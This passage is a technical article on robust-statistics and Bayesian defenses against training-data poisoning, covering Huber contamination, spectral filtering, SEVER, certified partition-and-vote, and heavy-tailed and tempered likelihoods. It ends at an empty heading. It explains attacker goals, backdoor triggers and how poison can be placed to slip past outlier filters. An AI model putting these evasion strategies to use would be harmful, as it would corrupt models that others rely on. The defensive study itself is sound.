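# Bayesian and robust-statistics defenses against training-data poisoning when the attacker is uncertain

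## Poisoned data as contamination of unknown size and purpose

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or deletes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model serves the attacker's ends. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first such attacks to 2006, against programs that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Developers now gather much of their training data from the Internet, and few can vouch for all of it.

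A defender who suspects poisoning usually does not know how much of her data the attacker has corrupted or what he hopes to achieve. Statisticians have studied corrupted data of unknown origin since the 1960s, mostly with gross measurement errors in mind, and they have good ways of limiting the damage. Researchers have more recently asked whether a defender can do better by reasoning about the attacker's aims, and they disagree about the answer.

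Poisoning happens during training, whereas an evasion attack alters the inputs that a finished model receives. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give an example of evasion in which a spammer adds to each message one word that is common in legitimate mail. In their test, this lowered a spam filter's average accuracy from 0.886 to 0.761 and raised the share of spam that got through from 19% to 50%, although the filter itself had not changed. A poisoner would instead plant messages in the mail from which the filter learns, before it goes into service, and the damage would last until someone retrained the filter on clean data. NIST also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly.

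### Goals, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe a poisoner by what he wants, what he knows and what he can do. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, uses this scheme, and so do Rios Insua and colleagues.

An indiscriminate attacker wants the model to fail in general. NIST calls this an availability attack, because it can make the model unusable. The attacker has to change much of what the model has learned, usually while controlling little of the training data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) studies how someone who controls 1% of the data could cause a 10% increase in test error. A targeted attacker wants errors only on a few chosen cases, such as one particular piece of malware, and so needs less control over the training set. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that targeted attacks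 are also harder to notice, because the system still works for most users.

A backdoor attacker teaches the model a hidden response to a trigger. For example, he might add a small pattern to training images of one class until the model associates the pattern with that class, then add it to any image he wants the model to misclassify as that class. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The attacker has to tamper with data both in training and in use, and NIST knows of no other kind of attack that requires both.

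Some poisoners fit none of these descriptions. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes an attacker who needs to add only a small amount of data, once, to make a model leak other people's training records. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) considers an attacker who deletes or duplicates a handful of records to shift a few numbers in a statistical analysis or flip the decision based on it.

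An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send the model queries and read its answers. Rios Insua and colleagues think that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, and that partial knowledge (the "gray box") is the usual case in security. Researchers still study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Secrecy offers limited protection because, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, most black-box poisoners build a surrogate model, craft the poison against it, and count on the attack to transfer to the target.

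An attacker's capability is how much of the data he can reach and what he can do with it. Some attackers can insert records but cannot remove any. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot control the labels on his examples. Naveiro and colleagues give their attacker a budget that caps the total number of deletions and extra copies, and they also cap the copies of any single record. These caps reflect his limited resources and his wish to avoid detection.

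### Huber's model and strong contamination

The standard statistical description of bad data goes back to Peter Huber, who in 1964 supposed that observations come from a mixture:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the clean distribution, which the analyst wants to learn about, and Q is the outlier distribution, which the attacker chooses in a poisoning attack. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that is corrupted. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. The formula puts no restriction on Q, which may be concentrated on one absurd value or be indistinguishable from P. The formula is also the same for accidental and malicious corruption. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists a curator's errors and poisoning attacks among the causes of such contamination.

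Huber's attacker picks Q without seeing the clean points and can only add points to them, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) makes explicit. Strong contamination is a harsher model that removes both limits. The attacker inspects a clean sample of n observations and replaces any εn of them with whatever he likes.

Of the attacker's two extra powers, deleting data seems to matter more than seeing it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to a variant in which the attacker sees the sample first. Kamath, however, still describes how such differences affect the attacker's power as a research frontier.

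### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statisticians express uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is that distribution before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the data arrive. When the observations are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each observation adds its own term for or against each possible value. The ordinary calculation does not limit how large one observation's term can be.

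*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) uses the term "oblivious Bayesian" for an analyst who leaves the attacker out of both the prior and the likelihood.

### One hundred sensor readings

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity μ, and its clean readings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. An analyst knows the standard deviation and wants to estimate μ. She has 100 readings. The 95 clean ones average 0, which is also the true value of μ. An attacker planted the other five, all at 8. The average of all 100 readings is (95 × 0 + 5 × 8) / 100 = 0.4.

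LSHTM's *Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, a teaching page, works out the posterior for this kind of problem. If the prior for μ is normal with center φ and variance τ², the posterior is normal too, and its center is a weighted average of the data and the prior:

wȳ + (1 − w)φ, with w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here ȳ is the average of the n readings and σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. A flat prior gives every value of μ equal weight, which amounts to letting τ² grow without limit. Its total is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution, but the resulting posterior is (Nosedal, *Bayesian Inference for Normal Mean*). With a flat prior, w equals 1, so the posterior is centered at ȳ = 0.4 with a standard deviation of σ/√n = 0.1. The true value, 0, is four standard deviations from the center, and the analyst would put the probability that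 μ is zero or less at about 1 in 30,000.

Five readings at 8 outweigh 95 clean ones because the logarithm of the normal likelihood falls with the square of the distance between a reading and the proposed center. Moving the center slightly towards a distant reading therefore raises that reading's likelihood a great deal. Between the candidate centers μ = 0.4 and μ = 0, the true value, each reading at 8 favors 0.4 by (8² − 7.6²)/2 = 3.12 on the logarithmic scale, and the five together favor it by 15.6. The 95 clean readings favor 0, but only by 95 × 0.4²/2 = 7.6. The difference of 8 makes the posterior density at 0.4 roughly 3,000 times the density at 0.

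The analyst cannot detect the poisoning from her posterior. With a known spread, the posterior depends only on the number of readings and their average, so 100 honest readings averaging 0.4 would have produced the same posterior, with the same standard deviation of 0.1. A reading eight spreads from the center is next to impossible under her model, but it affects the posterior only through the average. A better prior would hardly help. A normal prior centered exactly on the truth, with a standard deviation of 1, would have moved the posterior center only from 0.4 to 0.396. To halve the error, she would have needed a prior standard deviation of 0.1, which means being as sure before seeing the readings as the 100 readings make her afterwards.

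The attacker needed only one reading. Kamath observes that one corrupted point can move the average arbitrarily far. Here a single reading at 40, among 99 that average 0, raises the average to 0.4, the same as five readings at 8 would. The median, the middle reading, does not have this weakness. Under strong contamination, five corrupted readings can shift the average further. The attacker would start with 100 clean readings that average 0 and replace the five lowest, which typically add up to about −10 in a sample of this size, with five 8s. The average would then be about 0.5.

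### How much, and to what end

The defender knows neither ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned, nor Q, the distribution of the poisoned data, and cannot determine either from the average alone. Poisoning shifts the average by ε times the distance between the centers of P and Q. If μ = 0, an average of 0.4 could come from 5% of readings at 8, 10% at 4, or 1% at 40. It could also come from unpoisoned data with μ = 0.4.

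She learns more from the individual readings than from their average, since five 8s stand out in any plot. Even so, the readings can only give her a minimum for the share of bad data. Because Q may imitate P, another fifteen of her readings could have come from the attacker and looked ordinary, so no inspection of the data sets an upper limit on ε. Not knowing ε usually matters little for a robust estimate of the center, according to Kamath, but it matters a great deal for a statement of how far off that estimate may be. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) calls this second problem substantially more challenging when ε is unknown, because the error bound she would report depends on ε.

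The attacker's purpose determines which values he plants. An attacker who wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible would enter 8,000 rather than 8. If the operator shuts down a machine whenever the posterior center exceeds 0.3, and the attacker wants the shutdown, five readings slightly above 6 are enough, and they are less conspicuous than five at 8. An attacker who expects someone to screen the data might choose 2.5, a value that clean readings sometimes reach, and accept a shift of only 0.125. If he wanted the operator to miss a real rise in μ, he would plant low readings. The example leaves out backdoors because a list of numbers has no inputs on which to place a trigger.

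A defender who knew the attacker's purpose would therefore know a good deal about Q, and game theory is one way to work out attacks from purposes. It usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that this is known. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt this assumption in security, where adversaries try to hide this information.

Researchers have proposed four ways to defend against poisoning when the attacker is uncertain. Robust statisticians look for estimators, such as the median, whose error stays below a stated bound whatever the distribution Q of the poisoned points, provided that their share ε of the data stays below a limit. Some Bayesians keep the prior and the posterior but replace the ordinary likelihood with one that gives less weight to points that fit the model badly. Others score each training point for suspicion and remove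 or down-weight the worst before or during training. In adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua and colleagues advocate, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals and beliefs, uses them to estimate how likely each attack is, and chooses the defense that maximizes her own expected utility.

These camps disagree about how much a defender should assume about Q. The defender can assume nothing, assume that points from Q will look unusual beside the clean ones, or treat Q as the choice of an attacker whose aims the defender can guess. Stronger assumptions allow more accurate estimates when they hold, but the camps dispute how often they will hold against an attacker who gains by violating them.

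## Guarantees against any attacker with a limited share of the data

An attacker hides his aims and can change them. If a defender discards the highest sensor readings because she expects him to push her estimate up, he can plant low ones instead. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the range of possible attacks is almost limitless, so a defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Their white-box attacker knows both the clean data and the defender's algorithm. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, report that defenses built on rules of thumb have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

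Robust statisticians therefore try not to guess about the attacker. For each available method, the defender finds the most damage any Q could do with a share ε of the data, then picks the method for which that damage is smallest. This is the worst-case, or minimax, defense. Its bound holds whether the attacker wants to cause a shutdown or prevent one, and also when there is no attacker and the sensor is faulty.

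### The error floor

Even the best method leaves some error. To see why, suppose the defender has unlimited readings, so that chance plays no part and she knows the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ exactly. She still cannot recover P if some other clean distribution, with other poison added, would have given the same mixture. With two candidate clean distributions P₁ and P₂, the attacker needs poisons Q₁ and Q₂ such that

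(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

Wherever P₂ gives more probability than P₁, Q₁ has to fill the gap, and Q₂ has to fill the gaps in the other direction. The total gap on each side is (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. The poison makes up only ε of the mixture, so it can fill the gap exactly when

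TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) prove in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that, in estimation problems generally, no method can avoid an error from contamination of the order of the largest difference between two parameters whose distributions satisfy this condition.

For the sensor, with ε = 0.05, the limit on the total variation distance is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centers d apart, this distance equals the probability that a standard normal reading falls between −d/2 and d/2. That probability reaches 0.0526 when d is 0.132, so the defender cannot tell a center of 0 from a center of 0.132. Her safest report is the midpoint, which is wrong by 0.066 either way.

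The poison that achieves this looks ordinary. If the true center is 0, the attacker plants readings above 0.066, most commonly near 1 and seldom beyond 3. If the true center is 0.13, he plants the mirror image of these on the low side. Both cases produce the same mixture, so more data does not help the defender. The floor rises with ε, to 0.14 at 10% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. At 50% the permitted distance is 1, and no two distributions are further apart than that, so the defender can learn nothing about the center.

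The median attains this floor. If all the poison lies above the center, the median of the mixture is the point with 52.6% (0.5/0.95) of the clean readings below it, which is 0.066 for a standard normal distribution. The result is the same whether the planted readings are at 8 or at 8,000, and no other choice of Q moves the median further. The five readings at 8 that moved the average of 100 readings to 0.4 would typically shift the median by about 0.066.

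With only 100 readings, though, chance causes more error than poisoning, since the median of 100 clean readings has a standard deviation of about 0.125. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives the sample size needed for the median's guarantee as on the order of 1/ε², which is 400 readings here. With 10,000 readings, the chance error falls to about 0.013, while the error from poisoning is still 0.066.

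Under strong contamination, the error floor and the median's error both nearly double. When the attacker also deletes low readings, the median moves to 0.126, the point with 55% of the original clean readings below it.

These guarantees require assumptions about P, though not about Q. *Recent Advances* gives an example in which the defender assumes too little to estimate the mean. She knows only that one value has probability ε and that this value is the mean. With clean data, she could find it by waiting for a value to repeat, but an attacker who controls a share ε of the sample can remove every copy, leaving no information about the mean. Less extreme ignorance only raises the minimum error. If she knows only that the clean distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal's, the minimum error rises from the order of ε to the order of ε√log(1/ε). If she knows only that its variance is bounded,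 the minimum error is of the order of √ε, or about 0.22 at 5% contamination, before a constant factor.

### Why dimension matters

Machine-learning data usually has many dimensions. An email filter, for example, may count 5,000 different words in each message, which makes each message a point in 5,000 dimensions. Suppose each sensor reading is a list of 1,000 independent measurements, each normal with spread 1, and the defender takes the median of each measurement separately. The attacker can shift every median by 0.066. By the Pythagorean theorem, the estimated center is then 0.066 × √1,000 ≈ 2.1 from the true one. At 10,000 dimensions the distance would be 6.6. The floor is the same in any number of dimensions, because the total variation distance between two such distributions depends only on how far apart their centers are. At 1,000 dimensions, the error of the coordinate-wise median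 is therefore about 32 times the floor.

An attacker could do this with points that lie at a normal distance from the center. Suppose the attacker plants points with the value 1 in all 1,000 measurements. Each lies √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the true center, and so does a typical clean point, because 1,000 small random deviations add up to about that much. A rule that discards distant points would therefore have to discard clean data too. The planted points shift the plain average by 0.05 × 31.6 ≈ 1.6, so the average does better here than the coordinate-wise median, whose error is 2.1. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also have an error that grows with the square root of the dimension.

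Tukey's median is a generalization of the median that does keep its guarantee. It is the most central point when the data are viewed from every direction at once. Chen and colleagues show that its error is of the best possible order in any dimension. With n points in d dimensions, it can tolerate roughly √(nd) outliers before they add more error than chance does, compared with roughly √n for the coordinate-wise median. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is about 1,000 outliers compared with about 100.

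Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute in general, and no fast algorithm for it is known. *Recent Advances* describes another procedure with the same accuracy, but its running time grows like 2^d. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists robust estimation among the problems where fast algorithms seem unable to reach the accuracy the data allow.

### The spectral filter

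In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found robust estimators that run in reasonable time and whose error depends little or not at all on dimension. The defender does not need to find every planted point, and most later methods build on this insight. Poison scattered in random directions mostly cancels out. Only points that push the average the same way do much harm, and they necessarily increase the variance of the data in that direction.

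An attacker who shifts the average also increases the variance. To shift the average by δ in some direction, a share ε of the points must lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the true average in that direction. These points add at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. For example, shifting the average by 0.1 with 5% of the data adds at least about 0.2 to a variance that should be 1.

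The filter looks for that excess:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the data. The covariance matrix records how much the points vary in every direction.
2. Find the matrix's top eigenvector, which is the direction of greatest variance, and its eigenvalue, which is the variance in that direction.
3. If this variance is not much more than clean data would show, stop and report the average.
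4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction, remove the points that lie further out than clean data would allow, and go back to step 1.

In the example with 1,000 measurements per point, the planted points are about as far from the true center as the clean points, so distance alone doesn't reveal them, but they all lie in the same direction. Along that direction they are 31.6 from the center, while clean points are rarely more than 4 away. The planted points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 48, and one round of filtering removes all of them.

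Step 4 may also remove clean points. For normally distributed data, the basic version sets its threshold so that at least two-thirds of the points removed are poison, which leaves the data cleaner after each round. A randomized version scores each point by its squared distance along the direction, draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, and removes everything above it. On average this removes at least as much poison as clean data, which is enough for the proof. Each round removes the highest-scoring point, so the procedure must end. On real datasets it usually ends after a few rounds.

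When the filter stops, the error of the average is bounded even if some poison remains. For clean data from a normal distribution with known spread, the error is at most on the order of ε√log(1/ε) under strong contamination. At 5% contamination, that is 0.087 times a constant that the survey does not try to make small. The guarantee also requires on the order of d/ε² points, or 400,000 in this example. If the attacker can only add points, a more elaborate filter reduces the error to the order of ε. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the error is on the order of √ε, which is the best any method can do.

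Improving on the ε√log(1/ε) error rate under strong contamination looks difficult. Researchers have proved that doing so takes more than polynomial time for a broad class of algorithms that use only averages of functions of the data.

### SEVER: filtering gradients

The gradient of a training example's loss measures how that loss changes with the model's parameters. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient across the examples is close to zero, so an attacker who wants a different model has to bias that average. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the spectral filter to the gradients.

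The SEVER algorithm first trains the model as usual. It then computes the gradient of every training example at the final parameters, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It scores each example by the squared projection of its centered gradient onto that direction. SEVER removes some of the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model, repeating the process until it finds no more examples to remove. It works with any training method that ends near a point where the average gradient is zero, so in principle it can be used with neural networks.

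If the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, then with probability at least 9/10 SEVER ends at parameters where the size of the true average gradient is at most on the order of σ√ε, plus any error from the training method. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters. If the loss is convex, it also limits how much worse the model can be than the best one. For a neural network, it guarantees only that the gradient of the true loss is small, which can be the case even when the model is poor.

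Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, with 5,116 features per message. They ran 96 configurations of a poisoning attack that other researchers had designed to evade outlier removal. Without poison, the filter misclassified 3% of test messages. With 1% poison, SEVER's worst result was 7.3%, while the worst results of the other defenses ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The other defenses also scored and removed points, but used measures such as a point's loss or its distance from the average.

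With 3% of the data poisoned, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5% because of six of the 48 attacks at that level. In those six, the model classified some of the poison correctly in the first round, so those points had no gradient and SEVER did not flag them. They became easier to detect once SEVER had removed the other poison, and a third round of filtering reduced the error on all six attacks to at most 7.4%.

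On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER, 1.51 to 2.33 with alternative defenses, and 1.23 without poison. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defense because they removed mainly good data, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

These experiments make the method look better than it is. The guarantee applies to a randomized filter, but Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler rule that removes a fixed fraction of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds. They set that fraction using the true ε, which a real defender would not know. The attacker chose among configurations of an existing attack instead of designing a new one to evade SEVER's scoring. Later researchers have found poisoned data that passes such filters.

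### An upper bound on the damage

The guarantees so far hold up to unspecified constants, so they don't give a numerical bound for a particular dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues calculate a number for a given dataset, aiming to find the highest test loss the attacker can cause. The defender discards training points that fall outside a permitted region, then trains a classifier with a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global minimum. The attacker may add up to εn points to n clean ones, so ε here is measured relative to the clean data.

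The calculation uses the fact that training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the data it receives. Take any other model θ. The trained model's loss on the clean data is no more than its loss on all the data, which is no more than θ's loss on all the data. That in turn is no more than

θ's average loss on the clean data + ε × (the largest loss θ has on any permitted point)

Every θ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, and the defender wants the lowest one. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly picking the permitted point that the current θ fits worst and adjusting θ to fit it better. The points it picks also form an attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

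This ceiling relies on two approximations, so it is a true guarantee only if the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data and the filter does not discard clean points that matter to the model.

Steinhardt and colleagues started with an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class and discards points that lie too far from it, or too far out along the line between the two centers. On two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, their algorithm certified test errors of at most 7% and 10%, even when the attacker added points equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. When the task was to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, adding just 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which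 gave the attacker a lot of room to place harmful points that the defender would not discard.

A real defender has to estimate the class centers from data that may already be poisoned. With up to 5% poison, the image tasks were still safe. At 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centers, and the permitted region with them, and then place points that the idealized defender would have rejected. The error rose from 1% to 40% in telling 1s from 7s, and from 1% to 22% in telling dogs from fish. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that outlier removal must itself resist poisoning, which is the purpose of the spectral filter.

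The certificate also requires the clean data as an input, so it can be used to evaluate a defense at the design stage but not to certify a deployed model. The upper bound does not hold for neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### Partition and vote

Another kind of certificate works for any model and assumes nothing about the clean data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues attribute it to Levine and Feizi (2021). The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new input. Each example must be assigned to a part based on that example alone, for instance by a hash (a fixed scrambling function) of its contents. An inserted example then reaches only one part and can change only one model's vote.

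The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 1,000 models classify an email, with 800 voting for spam and 100 for the runner-up among several other categories. Each inserted example can change at most one vote, which lowers the leader's count by at most one and raises the runner-up's by at most one. After 349 insertions, spam still leads by at least 451 to 449. After 350, the count could be tied at 450, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. The spam label is therefore certified against up to 349 inserted examples, wherever the attacker puts them and whatever his goal.

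The attacker does better if he can replace examples, as under strong contamination. Removing one example changes one part, and adding another may change a second, so each replacement could change two votes. The same email would then be safe against up to 174 replacements.

The argument holds even though the defender sees only the votes of models trained on possibly poisoned data. If fewer than 350 of the training points were planted, removing them could not have changed the winner, so the vote gives the same answer as it would have with clean data.

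The certificate is a number of points, which may be a small share of the data. In a training set of 50,000 examples, 349 points are 0.7%. The attacker needs to corrupt only the models he chooses, and the calculation assumes that one well-placed example is always enough to corrupt each.

### Certified methods in 2025 and 2026

That last assumption is usually too pessimistic, because a model trained on thousands of examples seldom reverses its answer over one wrong label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve the certificate for attackers who can change only labels by calculating how many labels must change to flip each model's vote. If ten models vote eight to two, the older certificate guarantees the result against only two changed labels. But if flipping any one model's vote takes at least 40 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 120 to flip the three votes that would force a tie, so the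 result is safe against 119.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ten models with the new certificate withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 models did with the old one. This casts doubt on the belief that strong certificates require very many models. However, the exact calculation applies to idealized networks of unlimited width. Earlier, an exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, and a method for ordinary networks gave bounds so loose that they became meaningless after a few steps of training. Even for linear classifiers, exact answers require a lot of computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes how many labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction, but the work grows exponentially with the amount of data. For larger datasets, it splits the data, solves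 each part and adds up the results, which gives a lower bound on that number.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues still call partition-and-vote the state of the art among certified defenses against general poisoning, and several groups are extending it to new kinds of data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats the choice of each next word or word fragment as a vote among many options. It also examines how many answers in a group withstand an attacker who has one budget for all of them. This is a fairer test than certifying each answer as if the whole budget went to it. In a network of linked records, such as a social graph, a change to one record could affect several parts of the partition because records may depend on each other. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the certificate still holds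 if no record's assignment to a part depends on any other record that the attacker can change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) instead certifies against backdoors using measures of how much two distributions differ.

### What the guarantees cost

These defenses can reduce accuracy even if nobody attacks. On clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more readings than the average to be equally accurate. Filters discard some good examples. For example, in one version of their defense, Steinhardt and colleagues set the thresholds at a level that 30% of the clean data exceeds. If partition-and-vote divides 50,000 examples among 1,000 models, each model trains on only 50, and a vote among such weak models may also be inaccurate. Using fewer parts improves each model but reduces the amount of poison the certificate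 covers, unless the defender can also show that single models resist some poison. On the drug-design data, however, removing a few points improved every method's accuracy when there was little poison, apparently because the original data already contained some bad measurements.

She also has to choose ε, because the spectral filter takes it as an input and SEVER's working version uses it to decide how much to remove. The guarantee no longer covers the attack she faces if she sets ε too low, and she discards good data and reports an unnecessarily wide margin of error if she sets it too high. Partition-and-vote does not need ε for training, but she must choose the number of parts in advance, and a certificate against 349 points helps only if she has reason to think the attacker planted fewer. Some estimators adapt to an unknown ε, at least for finding the center.

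Most of the bounds also concern average error, which many attackers do not care about. Steinhardt and colleagues, for example, study attacks on overall test loss rather than on particular examples or groups. If a defense guarantees that poisoning will raise a spam filter's error by at most one percentage point, the filter can still make up to 100 extra mistakes over 10,000 messages, and the attacker may be able to choose which ones. An attacker who needs only one fraudulent invoice to get through can succeed without violating the guarantee.

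Partition-and-vote certifies individual inputs, which is its great advantage against a targeted attack, but the protection varies by input. A message on which the models split 460 to 440 is guaranteed safe only against fewer than ten inserted points, and messages that resemble both spam and legitimate mail are most likely to split the vote. The certificate also guarantees only that the poison did not change the answer, so if models trained on clean data would have let the fraudulent invoice through, it certifies that mistake too.

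## Likelihoods that discount points the model finds unlikely

The median and the spectral filter give the defender an estimate and a limit on its error, but she often needs probabilities as well. The sensor's operator, for example, may want the probability that μ exceeds 0.3, so that he can weigh the harm of a needless shutdown against that of running a faulty machine. Robust Bayesians want to keep the posterior because it gives such probabilities directly. Five readings at 8 had so much influence on it because one reading can add an unlimited amount to the log-likelihood, and this is the only feature that robust Bayesians change.

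These likelihoods also don't require a model of the attacker. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, point out that analysts can usually describe clean data far more easily than outliers, which are by definition unanticipated. The defender needs only a model of the clean distribution P, which she already has, and a rule that gives a point less influence the worse it fits. Most of these rules don't require her to specify ε.

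The calculations below assume that the 95 clean sensor readings are spread like a typical normal sample and that the analyst knows their standard deviation is 1.

### Heavy tails

The simplest change is to replace the normal likelihood with one that has heavier tails, such as the Student-t distribution. Its density is proportional to (1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2), where r is the distance from the center and ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. Far from the center, the log density falls with log r instead of r², so a distant reading is somewhat unlikely instead of virtually impossible.

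With a flat prior, the posterior peaks at a weighted average of the readings, in which a reading at distance r from the peak has weight

(ν + 1) / (ν + r²)

With 4 degrees of freedom, a reading at the center has weight 5/4 and a reading at 8 has weight 5/68, about 6% as much. Each reading at 8 favors a center of 0.4 over 0 by only 0.24 in log-likelihood, compared with 3.12 under the normal likelihood. The five together favor 0.4 by 1.2, while the clean readings favor 0 by about 6. The posterior is centered near 0.04 and has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the true value lies well inside it.

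Under the normal likelihood, five readings slightly above 6 could push the center above 0.3. Under the Student-t likelihood, the attacker needs about 16 of the 100 readings to do this and must place them near 2.3, where a reading shifts the center most. On clean data, the Student-t likelihood needs only about 8% more readings than the plain average to reach the same accuracy.

Another heavy-tailed likelihood comes from Huber. Among all the distributions that a share ε of contamination can produce from a normal one, he looked for the one that carries the least information about the center. Koenker and Gu (2026) use this "least favorable" density in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, which is mainly about distrust of priors and of normal noise and does not involve an attacker. The density is normal in the middle and has exponential tails, so a reading's pull grows with distance up to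 a constant k and then stays there. For ε = 0.05, k is about 1.4. Five planted readings then shift the sensor's center by about 0.09, whether they are at 8 or at 8,000. The Student-t likelihood does better against readings at 8 because its pull weakens with distance instead of levelling off.

Heavy-tailed likelihoods have two limits. The analyst has to find a heavy-tailed substitute for her model, which is easy for a single normal measurement but harder for models with more structure. The protection also weakens as the share of bad data grows. In a simulated regression with 1,000 observations and noise with a standard deviation of 1, Fujisawa and colleagues added 6 to a randomly chosen share of the responses. With 40% of the responses shifted, the Student-t model's typical error on clean test data was 2.32, not much better than the normal model's 2.60. A perfect fit would have had an error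 of about 1. One likely reason the Student-t model did so poorly is that a distant point's influence on the fit falls only in inverse proportion to its distance, so 400 such points together still have a large influence. If the analyst also has to estimate the spread, the fitted distribution can widen until the shifted points look ordinary.

### Tempering and coarsening

Another approach leaves the likelihood's shape alone and raises all of it to a power ζ between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this tempering. The resulting posterior is proportional to

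prior × (likelihood of the first reading)^ζ × … × (likelihood of the last reading)^ζ

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for doing so. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model generated exactly the data observed. If some process has slightly corrupted the data, that assumption is false, and the analyst knows only that the clean data had a distribution close to the one she sees. She should therefore condition on closeness, not on an exact match. Miller and Dunson call the result a coarsened posterior. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, and since the analyst won't know how close is close enough, they put an exponential prior with mean 1/α on the allowed distance. The coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered one, with

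ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

This amounts to replacing the sample size n with nζ, which never exceeds α however much data arrives.

Their example is an experimenter who wants to know whether a coin is fair and suspects that recording errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If the recorded share settles at 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rules out a fair coin, while the coarsened posterior continues to favor it. If the share is 56%, both reject fairness. This is an improvement for large datasets with small flaws, where an ordinary posterior becomes extremely sure of things that are slightly false.

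Tempering does much less against the five planted readings. With a power of 0.5, the sensor posterior's standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.14, and the probability that μ is zero or less rises from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 430. The center stays at 0.4 because tempering scales every reading's contribution equally. If the analyst guesses correctly that corruption might shift the center by 0.4, the relative entropy between normal distributions that far apart is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, so she sets α = 1/0.08 = 12.5 and gets a standard deviation of 0.3. The true value is now plausible, with a probability of about 1 in 11 that μ is zero or less, but her best estimate is still 0.4.

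Even that guess is too low if the corruption is measured by relative entropy. If the planted readings were scattered around 8 with a spread of 1, the relative entropy between the poisoned distribution and the clean one would be about 1.4, because readings near 8 are so improbable under the clean model. Setting the mean allowed distance to 1.4 would leave the analyst with the equivalent of less than one reading. Miller and Dunson designed the method for small departures from the model, and a few extreme readings are not a small departure in relative entropy. Tempering also corrects only overconfidence and leaves the bias in place.

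### Replacing the likelihood with a bounded loss

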